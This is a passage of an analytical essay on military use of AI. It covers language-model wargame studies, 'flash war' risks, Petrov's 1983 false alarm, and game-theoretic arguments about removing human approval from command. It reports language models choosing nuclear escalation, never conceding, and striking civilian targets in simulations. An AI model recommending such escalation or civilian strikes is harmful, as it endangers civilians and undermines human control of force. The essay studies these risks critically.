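*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in two-player games. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

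Every game included nuclear alerts or threats, and 95 per cent included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight concession options in the tournament. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only once by choice. The other two times, a rule that simulates accidents raised an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the top of the scale.

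### How much depends on the rules of the game

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme it was, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Conceding would have lost territory, and players had no voters or allies to please and no ruined cities to govern afterwards. The models may therefore have been playing well under those rules.

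Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made the reward for launching even plainer. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate, and a launch always won. When the country would have won without launching, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to reason only in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while adding one to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37 per cent.

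*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 expert-written crisis scenarios in which real nuclear-armed states sought advice. The models chose from five answers, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use, with no reward for winning. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

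GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs under every condition and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study, but almost never chose nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues. A fixed tendency in the model can't explain such different results, so they reflect the games at least as much as the model.

A model can give different advice each time it is asked the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An officer who asks it five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that answer at least once. If he already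 favours a threat, he can show the commander that answer and leave out the others.

On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Part of the difference may reflect real policy, because some states threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

Scores can also mislead. Rivera and colleagues subtracted 2 points for a peaceful action, added 60 for a nuclear one, and scored other actions in between. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-4 never chose violence and Llama 2 occasionally chose a nuclear strike, yet GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points and Llama 2 averaged 4.4. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions and its minor provocations added up.

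Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think the alarm about escalation is premature. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to consider de-escalation strategies before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and lowering its temperature, which makes its output less random, cut the score by 48 per cent. These are large reductions for such simple changes. But a model that always recommended doing nothing would score even lower, and the experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. Military staff who wanted aggressive options could also prompt the model for them.

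These rates are hard to judge without knowing what people would do. Rivera and colleagues point out that people tend to be more cautious in similar wargames, but no people played their game, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers either. Even a direct comparison would leave out the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962, because wargame players know that nobody will die. Payne suggests that models may lack this fear. He also suggests that human restraint may be weaker than it looks, because nuclear weapons have existed for only 80 years and the world may have avoided nuclear war partly through luck that could run out.

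In most of these simulations the model acted as the leader, but in a headquarters it would more likely draft options for one. A president can reject a proposed nuclear alert, but would find it harder to notice that a list containing a blockade, an air strike and an alert has no offer to talk. Payne's result on concessions suggests that a model could leave out such an offer. The models in Jensen and colleagues' study chose restraint when it was on the list. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, chose no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers.

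### Advice that widens a war by hitting civilians

A war can also spread because of what one side hits, for instance if civilian deaths bring in another country. Drinkall's 2025 benchmark measures how often language models choose civilian targets. He ran 90 simulations of an air war, with six countries, 14 turns and up to three actions per country per turn. Depending on the model, 16.7 to 66.7 per cent of simulations included at least one strike on a civilian target. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 such strikes per simulation, compared with 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5. Only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant.

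Expected deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets also rose, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These estimates come from a table that assigns 30 deaths to a railway station and 210 to a hospital, each the average of three past attacks. The estimates are useful for comparing models but don't predict real casualties.

The benchmark tests whether a model will choose a forbidden target, but not whether it can recognise one. The list of actions named the targets, so a model that struck a "civilian hospital" had that label in its prompt. At Minab, the database labelled a school as a military site, so even a model that always obeyed the law on civilian targets could have recommended that strike.

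### The "flash war"

Two automated forces could fight each other even if no machine had advised their leaders. Paul Scharre and others call this danger a "flash war", after the "flash crash" on American stock markets on 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by two US market regulators, an investment firm used a program that afternoon to sell futures contracts (agreements whose value follows the stock market) worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its pace to the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought contracts and passed them back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell to about 9 per cent below the previous day's close, but soon recovered most of the loss.

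Each program did roughly what its owner had built it to do. Experts still dispute how much the big sale mattered. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel. Those orders misled other traders' programs, and an enemy could similarly feed false signals to automated forces.

Imagine two countries, North and South, with automated forces around a disputed island.

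1. Wind pushes a northern drone towards a southern warship.
2. Four seconds later, the ship's software switches on the radar that guides its missiles, in case it has to shoot.
3. At nine seconds, northern software classifies the radar signal as preparation to fire and jams it.
4. At 15 seconds, the ship's software treats the jamming as the start of an attack and shoots down the drone.
5. At 25 seconds, a northern battery on the shore, programmed to protect the drones, fires at the ship.

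Each side sees its own reactions as defensive. An officer who needs a minute to understand the first alert finds out about all five events at once.

Such a clash grows if each side answers with more force than the other just used, however fast the moves come. Suppose each move uses k times as much force as the one before. After ten moves, the force has changed by a factor of k¹⁰, so it has grown about sixfold if k is 1.2 and shrunk to about a tenth if k is 0.8. Speed affects how much time people have to stop the clash. Ten moves take less than a minute at five seconds each. If people spend 20 minutes on each move, ten take more than three hours, and somebody may telephone the other side in that time.

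A runaway exchange is less likely in war than in trading, because a program can sell a contract in a fraction of a second, but drones take time to fly and launchers run out of missiles. The chain above also requires software that acts unless a human stops it, whereas Maven and similar systems draft orders for approval. If an officer had to approve the shot at the drone, the chain would probably stop there.

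A runaway clash between military systems would be more dangerous than a market crash, partly because it would be harder to stop or reverse. A stock exchange can monitor every trade on its system and halt trading under rules its members have accepted. During the flash crash, the futures exchange's computers stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No authority can halt two armies at once, and each would fear that the other might use a pause to reload. Losses such as a sunken ship can't be reversed. Rivals also hide their software from each other, so they can't test how the two systems will interact.

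### Petrov's few minutes

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He later said he doubted the warning because nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, the system was new and ground radars showed nothing. Even so, he put his chance of being right at about fifty-fifty. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

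It is unclear how close the world came to war, because Petrov could not launch anything and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. But his first reason for doubting the alarm shows what a sceptical person can contribute when a warning system raises one.

Suppose leaders believe that the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 100,000. Their warning system never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the odds of an attack are about 1 to 100. Suppose the alarm also shows only a few missiles, as would happen in one real attack in 50 but in half of all false alarms. The odds then fall to about 1 to 2,500. But if a crisis has already persuaded leaders that the chance of an attack that night is one in 100, the same alarm means that the chance of an attack is about 29 per cent. The KGB's VRYAN model may have raised such fears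 in Moscow before Petrov's alarm.

Software could apply Petrov's rule that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, if its designers had thought of it. Listing in advance every odd detail that might make an officer suspicious during an alert would be harder.

Leaders also need time to work out what they want. Payne notes that the recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis ran to 43 hours. A missile from a Russian silo takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes much less. When GPT-5.2 played Payne's games, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of those without a deadline and in all of those with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a staff that tested a model without a deadline could get very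 different advice from it in an emergency.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never be used otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, because precautions against one failure can cause the other. Coded locks and a rule that two people must act together help prevent an unauthorised launch, but they could block a genuine order if the codes or one of the people were missing. Spare radio links and deputies with the authority to launch make retaliation more certain, but they create more ways for a mistaken or unauthorised launch to happen.

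Warning systems face a similar trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Artificial intelligence could reduce both errors if it added real information, for example by comparing satellite images with radar and radio traffic. But there are no recorded nuclear attacks to train it on. Testers would also need about 300 years of operation without a false alarm to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system gives fewer than one a century. Simulations can add experience, but they cover only the faults their designers have imagined.

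Combining all the data can also remove a safeguard. In November 1979, a training scenario caused screens at the North American air defence headquarters to show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no attack. Software that gave them only one combined estimate would have made this comparison harder.

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China said so jointly in 2024. These promises still allow software to produce the warning, the assessment of the enemy's intentions and the list of options that humans rely on to decide.

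Automation can also give leaders time. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a small crew kept the final decision. Leaders who trusted the system would have had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. But Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them. A government could be tempted to give up some control to make its threats more convincing.

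### Can better intelligence calm a crisis?

Better information can make war less likely if fear of a surprise attack is pushing leaders towards war. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for these missiles. Satellites later let each government check that the other was keeping to arms treaties.

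Software could extend this by searching far more images than analysts can. Finding nothing is useful too. If a search would detect preparations for an attack nine times out of ten and finds none, an attack is about ten times less likely than before, which gives a leader a better reason to wait. Detecting preparations could also give diplomats days to act instead of minutes, or remove the surprise that an attacker was counting on. But warning does not always prevent an attack. The United States and Britain publicly warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and Russia still invaded in February 2022.

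The same tools can make an opponent less secure. Suppose a country relies on 20 mobile missile launchers to deter an attack, and an enemy has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance that at least one launcher survives to retaliate is

1 − 0.90²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

If better tracking raises the enemy's chance against each launcher to 99 per cent, that figure falls to about 18 per cent. This assumes that the enemy finds each launcher independently, but a small gain in tracking can still remove most of a country's confidence in its deterrent. Its leaders would then have a reason to launch early in a crisis, or to let local commanders launch without asking. The same satellite image may show whether an attack is coming, which tends to calm both sides, and where the other side's last weapons are, which can alarm them.

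### Pauses, hotlines and limits on automatic response

Armed forces can't rely on a referee to halt a clash, but each can limit its own software. For example, a force could let its ships shoot down incoming missiles automatically but require human approval before anything strikes the ship, base or battery that fired them. In the island example, the northern battery would then have held its fire while an officer found out what had happened to the drone. But if the attack is real, the battery may be destroyed while it waits.

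A hotline helps if the caller can explain what happened. Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to get through. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of Payne's games, and only the side that had escalated by accident knew it was one. A real commander might not know that his own side's escalation was an accident unless the software kept a log he could read quickly. The opponent also has to believe him, and an attacker would make the same excuse. Switching off a radar or pulling back drones at the same time would make the message more convincing. The other side must also answer the call. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

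Countries could agree on rules before a clash. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to keep their warships clear of each other and not to simulate attacks on each other. Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 that governments negotiate a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles. Such rules cover behaviour the other side can see, like how close a drone may come to a ship, so neither side has to inspect the other's software.

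Staffs can also change how they use a language model's advice. Jensen and colleagues recommend that researchers ask each question several times and shuffle the options. A headquarters could do the same and show the commander all the answers, along with at least one option to wait and one to negotiate.

A government can give itself the most time by deciding in advance not to launch nuclear weapons on a warning alone, so that its leaders could wait to see whether anything explodes. They will accept this policy only if they expect enough of their weapons to survive a first strike, and better tracking of launchers and submarines makes that harder to believe.

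## Does competition between states force automation?

A force that waits for human approval before its software strikes back accepts a delay that its enemy may refuse to accept. Many people who call automated command inevitable start from this difficulty. They argue that:

1. the side that decides and acts faster wins;
2. waiting for a person's approval slows a force down;
3. a rival may stop waiting;
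4. nobody can verify that the rival is still waiting;
5. each side therefore removes human approval, even if both would prefer to keep it.

Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, put the argument as a question, which Paul Scharre repeated to Rodriguez: "If our competitors go to Terminators, and their decisions are bad, but they're faster ..." Armed forces would have an ordinary reason to use machines that made better decisions than officers. Work was asking about a harder case, in which a force may have to copy a rival and use machines that make worse decisions than its own officers, because the machines are faster.

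### What do they call inevitable?

Work mostly argued for decision support. Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) summarises his view that success in battle will increasingly depend on making faster decisions with the help of algorithms. FedScoop reports that he most wanted to see AI used in networks that help human operators decide quickly.

Work was more cautious about weapons that decide entirely by themselves whom to attack and when. In an interview for *Army of None*, Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, he said the United States would build them only if its adversaries did so first and the weapons' speed put American forces at a disadvantage. Work did accept weapons that search an area and pick their own targets, as long as a person had chosen the area and judged the risk to others there. In 2016 he expected it to become clear within 10 to 15 years when and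 where the United States would delegate authority to machines.

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, predicts in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that AI alone will run the first, decisive battles of future wars, and that any country that has people approve or even supervise the machines' decisions will lose. His main assumption is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every kind of mental work at least as well as people, will arrive by 2035 at the latest. If AGI never arrives, he thinks AI specialised in war will have much the same effect.

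Even Lacey wants people to decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war. But he would let forces defend themselves without permission once an enemy attacks. Software would then have to determine whether an enemy had attacked, and the Soviet satellite system got that wrong in 1983.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also predicts that military leaders will "inevitably" conclude that AI should replace human operators, because it is faster and may be cheaper.

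| Who | What they expect | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Faster human decisions with help from AI | Advises or drafts for approval; more only if rivals go further and gain from it |
| Scharre | Strong pressure to remove people in some kinds of fighting, over decades | Acts unless stopped, or without a chance to intervene, in parts of a war |
| Scale AI, as Lacey describes its paper on the subject | People set goals and limits and can step in | Acts unless a human stops it |
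| Lacey | AI runs the opening battles | Acts without a chance to intervene |
| *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* | AI replaces human operators | Probably acts without a chance to intervene |

The spread of systems like Maven is good evidence for Work's main prediction but much weaker evidence for Lacey's, because people still approve the strikes Maven proposes.

### A game between two states

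A simple game shows when competition would push both sides to remove human approval. Two rival states each decide in secret whether to keep it or remove it. The table gives one state's payoff for each combination of choices, and the rival's payoffs mirror these. The numbers are invented, and e is the expected harm from machine error, which is the chance of each kind of error multiplied by the harm it would do.

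| | Rival keeps approval | Rival removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps approval | 3 | 0 |
| State removes approval | 4 − e | 2 − e |

Suppose first that machines rarely make serious mistakes, so that e is 0.5. A state that removes approval gets 3.5 instead of 3 if its rival keeps it, and 1.5 instead of 0 if its rival removes it. Removing approval is better in both cases, and the same is true whenever e is below 1. Both states therefore remove it and get 1.5 each, although they would have got 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

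*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle such games, includes a prisoner's dilemma in which a defence minister and a rival must each choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits. A staff that asked a model for advice could therefore get either answer, depending on the model's supplier.

If e is between 1 and 2, each state does best by matching the other. When e is 1.5, a state whose rival keeps approval gets 3 by keeping it too and 2.5 by removing it. If the rival has removed approval, the state gets 0.5 by removing it too and 0 by keeping it. Mutual restraint and mutual removal are therefore both stable. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligent AI, calls such situations trust dilemmas and considers them relatively common in arms races.

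How much trust a state needs depends on e. Let p be the chance, in its leaders' view, that the rival has removed approval. Keeping approval pays 3(1 − p) on average, and removing it pays

(4 − e)(1 − p) + (2 − e)p = 4 − e − 2p

Keeping approval is therefore better when p is less than e − 1. If e is 1.5, leaders should keep it if they think the rival is less than 50 per cent likely to have removed it. If e is 1.1, that threshold falls to 10 per cent.

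When e is above 2, a state does better by keeping approval, whatever its rival does. With e at 2.5, removing approval yields 1.5 instead of 3 against a rival that keeps it, and −0.5 instead of 0 against a rival that removes it. In that case, the answer to Work's question is to keep approval even when the rival removes it and makes mistakes as a result.

The result depends just as much on the value of speed. Suppose e is 0.5 again, where removing approval was always better, but being faster than the rival gains a state only 0.2 points, and a slower state still gets 2. A state that removes approval alone now gets 3.2 − 0.5 = 2.7, less than the 3 it would get by keeping it. If both remove approval, each gets 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by keeping it. Both states should therefore keep approval, although the machines are no less reliable than before.

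A single average also hides differences between errors. A guaranteed loss of 1.5 points and a 1 per cent chance of losing 150 both give an e of 1.5, but a government might fear the second far more. Leaders also act on their own estimate of e, which may leave out mistakes that kill foreign civilians. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges a related weakness in its model of an AI race, which treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe such as nuclear war. Dropping that assumption could make racing more tempting when the risk of catastrophe is low.

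Warnings about AI can give states reasons to join the race or to stay out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a race driven by fear, in which only those willing to compromise on safety keep up. It also warns that language models recommend escalation in simulated conflicts. Leaders who believe that warning will raise their estimate of e, which gives them a stronger reason to stay out.

### When does removing approval save enough time?

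In the earlier example, enemy howitzers move every 30 minutes. If an officer's approval takes two minutes, removing it changes the result only when the other steps take between 28 and 30 minutes. If the other steps take 48 minutes, the shells land too late even without the approval step, and if they take ten, the shells land in time even with it.

Human approval can take too long when a missile is approaching a ship. If the missile is 40 seconds away, approval takes 30 seconds and the ship's systems need another 15 to respond, the missile arrives five seconds before they can finish. Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes for such cases, but Scharre says armed forces have not used modes like these widely in combat. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Obama, served with the Hawk air defence missile during the Cold War. He told Scharre that his unit never used the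 Hawk's automatic mode, though he could imagine an emergency in which it would have had to.

Kendall also described a case that is harder to judge. In Israel he sat in a tank while his hosts fired a rocket-propelled grenade near it, and the tank's Trophy defence system intercepted the grenade automatically. The same system could in principle also fire back immediately at the source of the shot. That speed might prevent a second shot and save the crew, but without a person checking first, the system might also kill people standing nearby.

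Cyber attacks and the jamming of radios and radars can also happen too fast for people to react, and Work was willing to delegate authority to machines in those cases. Decisions such as whether to open a second front or which bridges to spare do not have to be made that quickly.

Decision-support software makes human approval look slow by speeding up the other steps. A two-minute approval is 4 per cent of the total time when the other steps take 48 minutes, but half of it when software cuts them to two. A commander who wants to save more time may then shorten the review without abolishing it. Johnson (2022) expects the line between machines that analyse and humans who decide to become increasingly blurred. Approval could shrink to a formality without any government deciding to remove it, and the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described in Gaza come close to that.

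Winning the opening battles quickly may also not decide the war. Lacey concedes that the loser of these machine-speed battles may refuse to accept defeat, or that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins. Soldiers on the ground would then have to fight on. This weakens his claim that a country with slower approval must lose, because it might survive the opening battles.

In his part of *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), Jon Lindsay points out that technology can speed up fighting without settling the political conflict. The US wars in Iraq and Afghanistan lasted longer than the ten years of the Trojan War. He and Avi Goldfarb argued in Brookings (2020) that machines can rarely replace people in war.

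### Would a rival go first?

According to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Kendall expected some adversaries to decide faster than the United States because they would care less about killing innocent people. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator Conundrum", which included the question of who would want to cross the line first.

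American officials usually have China in mind. Its armed forces are preparing for what they call "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI plays a central part in everything from drones to headquarters. China's 2019 defence white paper said such warfare was on the horizon. Scharre told Rodriguez that some Chinese scholars expect a "battlefield singularity", a point at which fighting becomes too fast for humans to control.

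Chinese officers and defence researchers have also published worries about AI that is unreliable or impossible to explain, and about losing control of escalation. The Communist Party is presumably concerned about political control as well, since the armed forces answer to it and commanders share authority with political officers. It therefore has reason to hesitate before giving commanders' decisions to a program.

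States can misjudge what a rival is doing and whether it works. In Breaking Defense (2020), Work warned that the United States might be losing the AI race to China. He suggested that the country consider copying China's Strategic Support Force, which combined satellites, cyber operations and electronic warfare under one command. China dissolved that force in 2024.

History offers support for the fear that restraint will collapse. Larry Schuette, research director at the US Office of Naval Research, told Scharre that the Navy said throughout the 1920s and 1930s that it would never use submarines to sink merchant ships without warning. It ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Schuette expected the same with autonomous weapons. He said the outcome would depend on "Is it December eighth or December sixth?", meaning whether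 the country had already been attacked.

But Schuette also saw little need for weapons that do more than carry out a person's decision, as they do now. The submarine order shows that leaders may drop a promise within hours if they think they need to, but not that they will need to drop human approval. In 1941 the Navy already knew what its submarines could do to merchant ships, whereas nobody yet knows whether removing human approval from a headquarters would help win a war.

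### Can either side check?

South Korea's SGR-A1, an armed robot that guards the border with North Korea, shows how hard it is to verify that a state has held back from automating a weapon. In 2007 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that the robot could fire by itself. In 2010 a spokesperson for the manufacturer, Samsung, said that it couldn't. Scharre concluded that no outsider could know without inspecting the robot. Even an inspection might not settle the matter for long, because new software can change what a weapon does. A software change gives Britain's Brimstone missile, for example, a mode in which it picks out vehicles itself.

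Headquarters software would be even harder to inspect. The difference between drafting an order and sending it might be one setting, which staff could change after the inspectors had left. *Once were warriors*, The Economist's review of Scharre's book, points out that arms control works only when verification is reliable. *The Manhattan Trap* explains that states often refuse the necessary inspections because they would reveal more than whether a state was complying. AI has so many civilian and military uses that inspectors would have to see much more, and a state may prefer an arms race to exposing its secrets.

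Verification may not have to be quick, though. Take e at 0.5 again, where removal wins if the states choose once, and suppose that they choose every year for ten years. If both keep approval throughout, each collects 30 points. A state that secretly removes it collects 3.5 points a year until the rival notices and does the same, then 1.5 a year. If the rival notices after n years, the cheat's total is

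3.5n + 1.5(10 − n) = 15 + 2n

which is more than 30 only if n is greater than 7.5. Inspectors who needed five years to catch a cheat would therefore still deter one. This reasoning fails if a secret advantage lets one side win a war outright before the other notices, and whether it could do so depends again on how much speed is really worth.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep human control. In the game, a state does better when its rival keeps human approval, whatever the state itself does, so it always has reason to want this. But the rival still needs a reason to agree, and the state making the demand would probably have to accept inspections too.

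### Jamming and the shortage of operators

Jamming can push armed forces towards autonomy even if no rival removes human approval. A drone that needs a person's permission to attack cannot attack once jamming cuts its link to that person. After visiting Ukraine, Scharre said on a Carnegie Council podcast that developers there were working on autonomy to cope with this problem.

Suppose a force launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the links to 80 of them. Without autonomy, only the other 20 can attack. If those 20 all hit their targets, and the 80 jammed drones can finish the attack alone and choose correctly half the time, even this poor autonomy triples the number of hits from 20 to 60. The remaining 40 drones may miss or hit something else. Better verification of a rival's rules on autonomy would not remove this incentive, because it comes from jamming rather than suspicion about those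 rules.

If a drone loses its link, an army could instead program it to return, or to attack only a target that a person chose before launch. Both options keep human approval but prevent some attacks, for example when the target has moved.

Remotely controlled drones also need pilots. Scharre says 10,000 of these drones need about 10,000 people to fly them, while one person could launch a self-flying swarm of 100. Training pilots is slow, but software, once written, costs almost nothing to copy.

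Jamming and the shortage of pilots create pressure to automate mainly weapons at the front. An officer in a headquarters usually sits near the computer that drafts the orders, so jamming doesn't stop him from approving a strike. It may stop the order from reaching the unit, but removing his approval wouldn't fix that. An army could therefore give its drones extensive autonomy and still have people approve every plan at division level.

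### An arms race or an "adoption competition"?

Scharre told the Carnegie Council in about 2024 that the competition is "not an arms race", because the best independent estimates put AI at about 1 per cent of US military spending. Rodriguez, summarising a later conversation with Scharre, repeats the figure and calls the rivalry with China an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the side whose organisation makes better use of AI. One per cent of a budget above $800 billion is still more than $8 billion a year, and the estimate predates the war with Iran. It also leaves out most of what private companies spend on the same technology.

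Adoption matters so much partly because of that private spending. Scharre says the Pentagon paid for 36 per cent of the world's research and development in 1960 and now pays for about 3 per cent. Armed forces have to bring in AI from companies, and China's can draw on similar commercial technology. Getting the software first is therefore worth less than knowing how to use it. Scharre says that working out how to use tanks or aircraft was what mattered most in past military revolutions.

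In an adoption competition, a country may gain more by repairing its ammunition data or training staff to spot a bad plan than by removing human approval sooner. But an army that uses AI well may find that approval has become its slowest step, so this kind of competition can also create pressure to remove it.

Scharre expects war to become faster and more automated, but he thinks it may take several decades before machines fight along a whole front too fast for people to intervene. He describes the obstacles in the transcript published by 80,000 Hours. Senior officers first have to imagine such a war, new companies have to get through a slow purchasing system, and units then have to experiment to learn what the equipment is good for.

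Professional identity also slows automation. US Air Force pilots wear flight suits to fly Reaper drones from a cockpit on the ground. The Army bought very similar drones from the same company, gave them to enlisted "operators" and adopted automatic take-off and landing earlier. But the Army sent its operators overseas during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan because soldiers expect to be where the war is, while the Air Force flew its drones from the United States.

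Trust is another obstacle. Work told CNAS (2020) that autonomy was held back partly because operators have to trust a machine to do a task as they expect before they delegate it. Some of this caution is sensible, because a force can't know in peacetime what an enemy will do to its systems.

War could bring change sooner than the decades Scharre forecasts. He says that fighting speeds up innovation and that armed forces change according to what works in battle. His forecast dates from October 2025, four months before the attack on Iran. That campaign showed how widely decision support had spread, but not that armed forces were giving up human approval. Drone warfare in Ukraine is better evidence that weapons are changing rapidly than that headquarters are.

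### Can calling something inevitable make it happen?

Critics of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt, object to the word "inevitable". Csernatoni and colleagues write of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" of AI-driven militarism. Elke Schwarz, one of the contributors, argues that visions of technology steer attention and research money. People who claim to know the future can then say what is needed to prepare for it, including in defence. For example, a government that expects wars fought at machine speed may buy systems designed to fight them and stop training officers to work without the software. After ten years, it would find automation very hard to give up.

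A prediction that automation is inevitable can also fulfil itself by changing what each state expects of its rival. In the game with e at 1.5, a state keeps approval if it thinks the chance that the rival has removed it is below 50 per cent. Suppose that speeches and articles calling automation inevitable raise both sides' estimates from 40 to 60 per cent. Both then remove approval, even though the technology hasn't changed, and each takes the other's decision as proof that the prediction was right. This happens only when e is between 1 and 2. Outside that range, a state's best choice doesn't depend on what it expects the rival to do.

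Csernatoni asks whom the vision of inevitable AI serves. Schwarz argues that it serves the executives who build AI and describe it as an overwhelming force, because they gain money and influence when others believe them. She cites Palantir's technology chief, who wrote 18 theses on reforming defence in response to what he saw as an undeclared emergency. Lacey's essay shows how such ideas can spread to people with no product to sell. The one major paper he says comes close to capturing the scale of the coming change is by Scale AI, Thunderforge's lead contractor.

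Predictions of this kind are also hard to disprove. Marijn Hoijtink argues that armed forces have adopted Silicon Valley's habit of treating failure as a necessary step towards progress. Critics then find it hard to object, because the military can always point to lessons learned or to the next experiment. This may help explain why the failures since SAGE have done so little to discredit automated command. Hoijtink adds that experiments now take place in real wars, so an army may be using a system before anyone has decided that it should.

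Ingvild Bode questions the reassurance that a human will stay in the loop. Working with a machine changes what people notice and how they decide, so someone may have formal control but little influence. She says armed forces tend to treat this as a technical problem that better design can solve, so each weakness in human oversight becomes a reason to develop more software. She would instead ask what the person in the loop is there to do, and whether they have the authority, information and time to do it. The answers depend on choices people make when they design and buy a system, and aren't determined by the technology.

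Csernatoni, drawing on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, also describes how the public and experts have come to imagine AI as all-knowing and present everywhere. An officer who thinks of AI this way may not ask which program is meant, what data it uses or who could switch it off. *Governing Acceleration*, by the student Anisha Mohammed in the Oxford Political Review, argues more simply that the speed of military decisions is a political choice, so calling AI warfare an inevitable result of technical progress is misleading.

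People who stand to gain from an argument may still be right. A company that sold tanks in 1935 stood to gain from saying that tanks would matter in the next war, and it was right. Such an interest is a good reason to distrust someone's unpublished test results, but it doesn't invalidate reasoning that anyone can check. The critics also have interests, since academics build careers on their positions.

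Supporters of the competitive argument can also deny that it is technological determinism. They claim that leaders who fear a faster rival will choose to remove the requirement for human approval, not that software forces them to. Critics therefore can't refute the argument just by showing that people choose. They have to show that leaders overestimate the value of speed, underestimate machine error or misjudge the rival. So far, they have written more about where the idea of inevitability comes from than about whether leaders make these mistakes.

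The critics could reply that nobody has measured the quantities independently, and that those who call removing human approval inevitable should have to prove it. It is reasonable to demand that proof from a defence ministry before it gives up approval, but the demand offers less protection against a rival who already believes the forecast. Even if the forecast began as a sales pitch, once the rival has removed approval and if e is 1.5, a state gets 0 by keeping approval and 0.5 by removing it too.

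## Have objections changed the course?

Armed forces keep automating partly because they fear a faster rival. Another reason is that a headquarters may find it very hard to give up software it depends on, even if its officers come to agree with the critics. Since 2018, employees, a supplier, members of Congress and foreign governments have tried to stop or limit military AI, with very different results.

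### How a system becomes hard to remove

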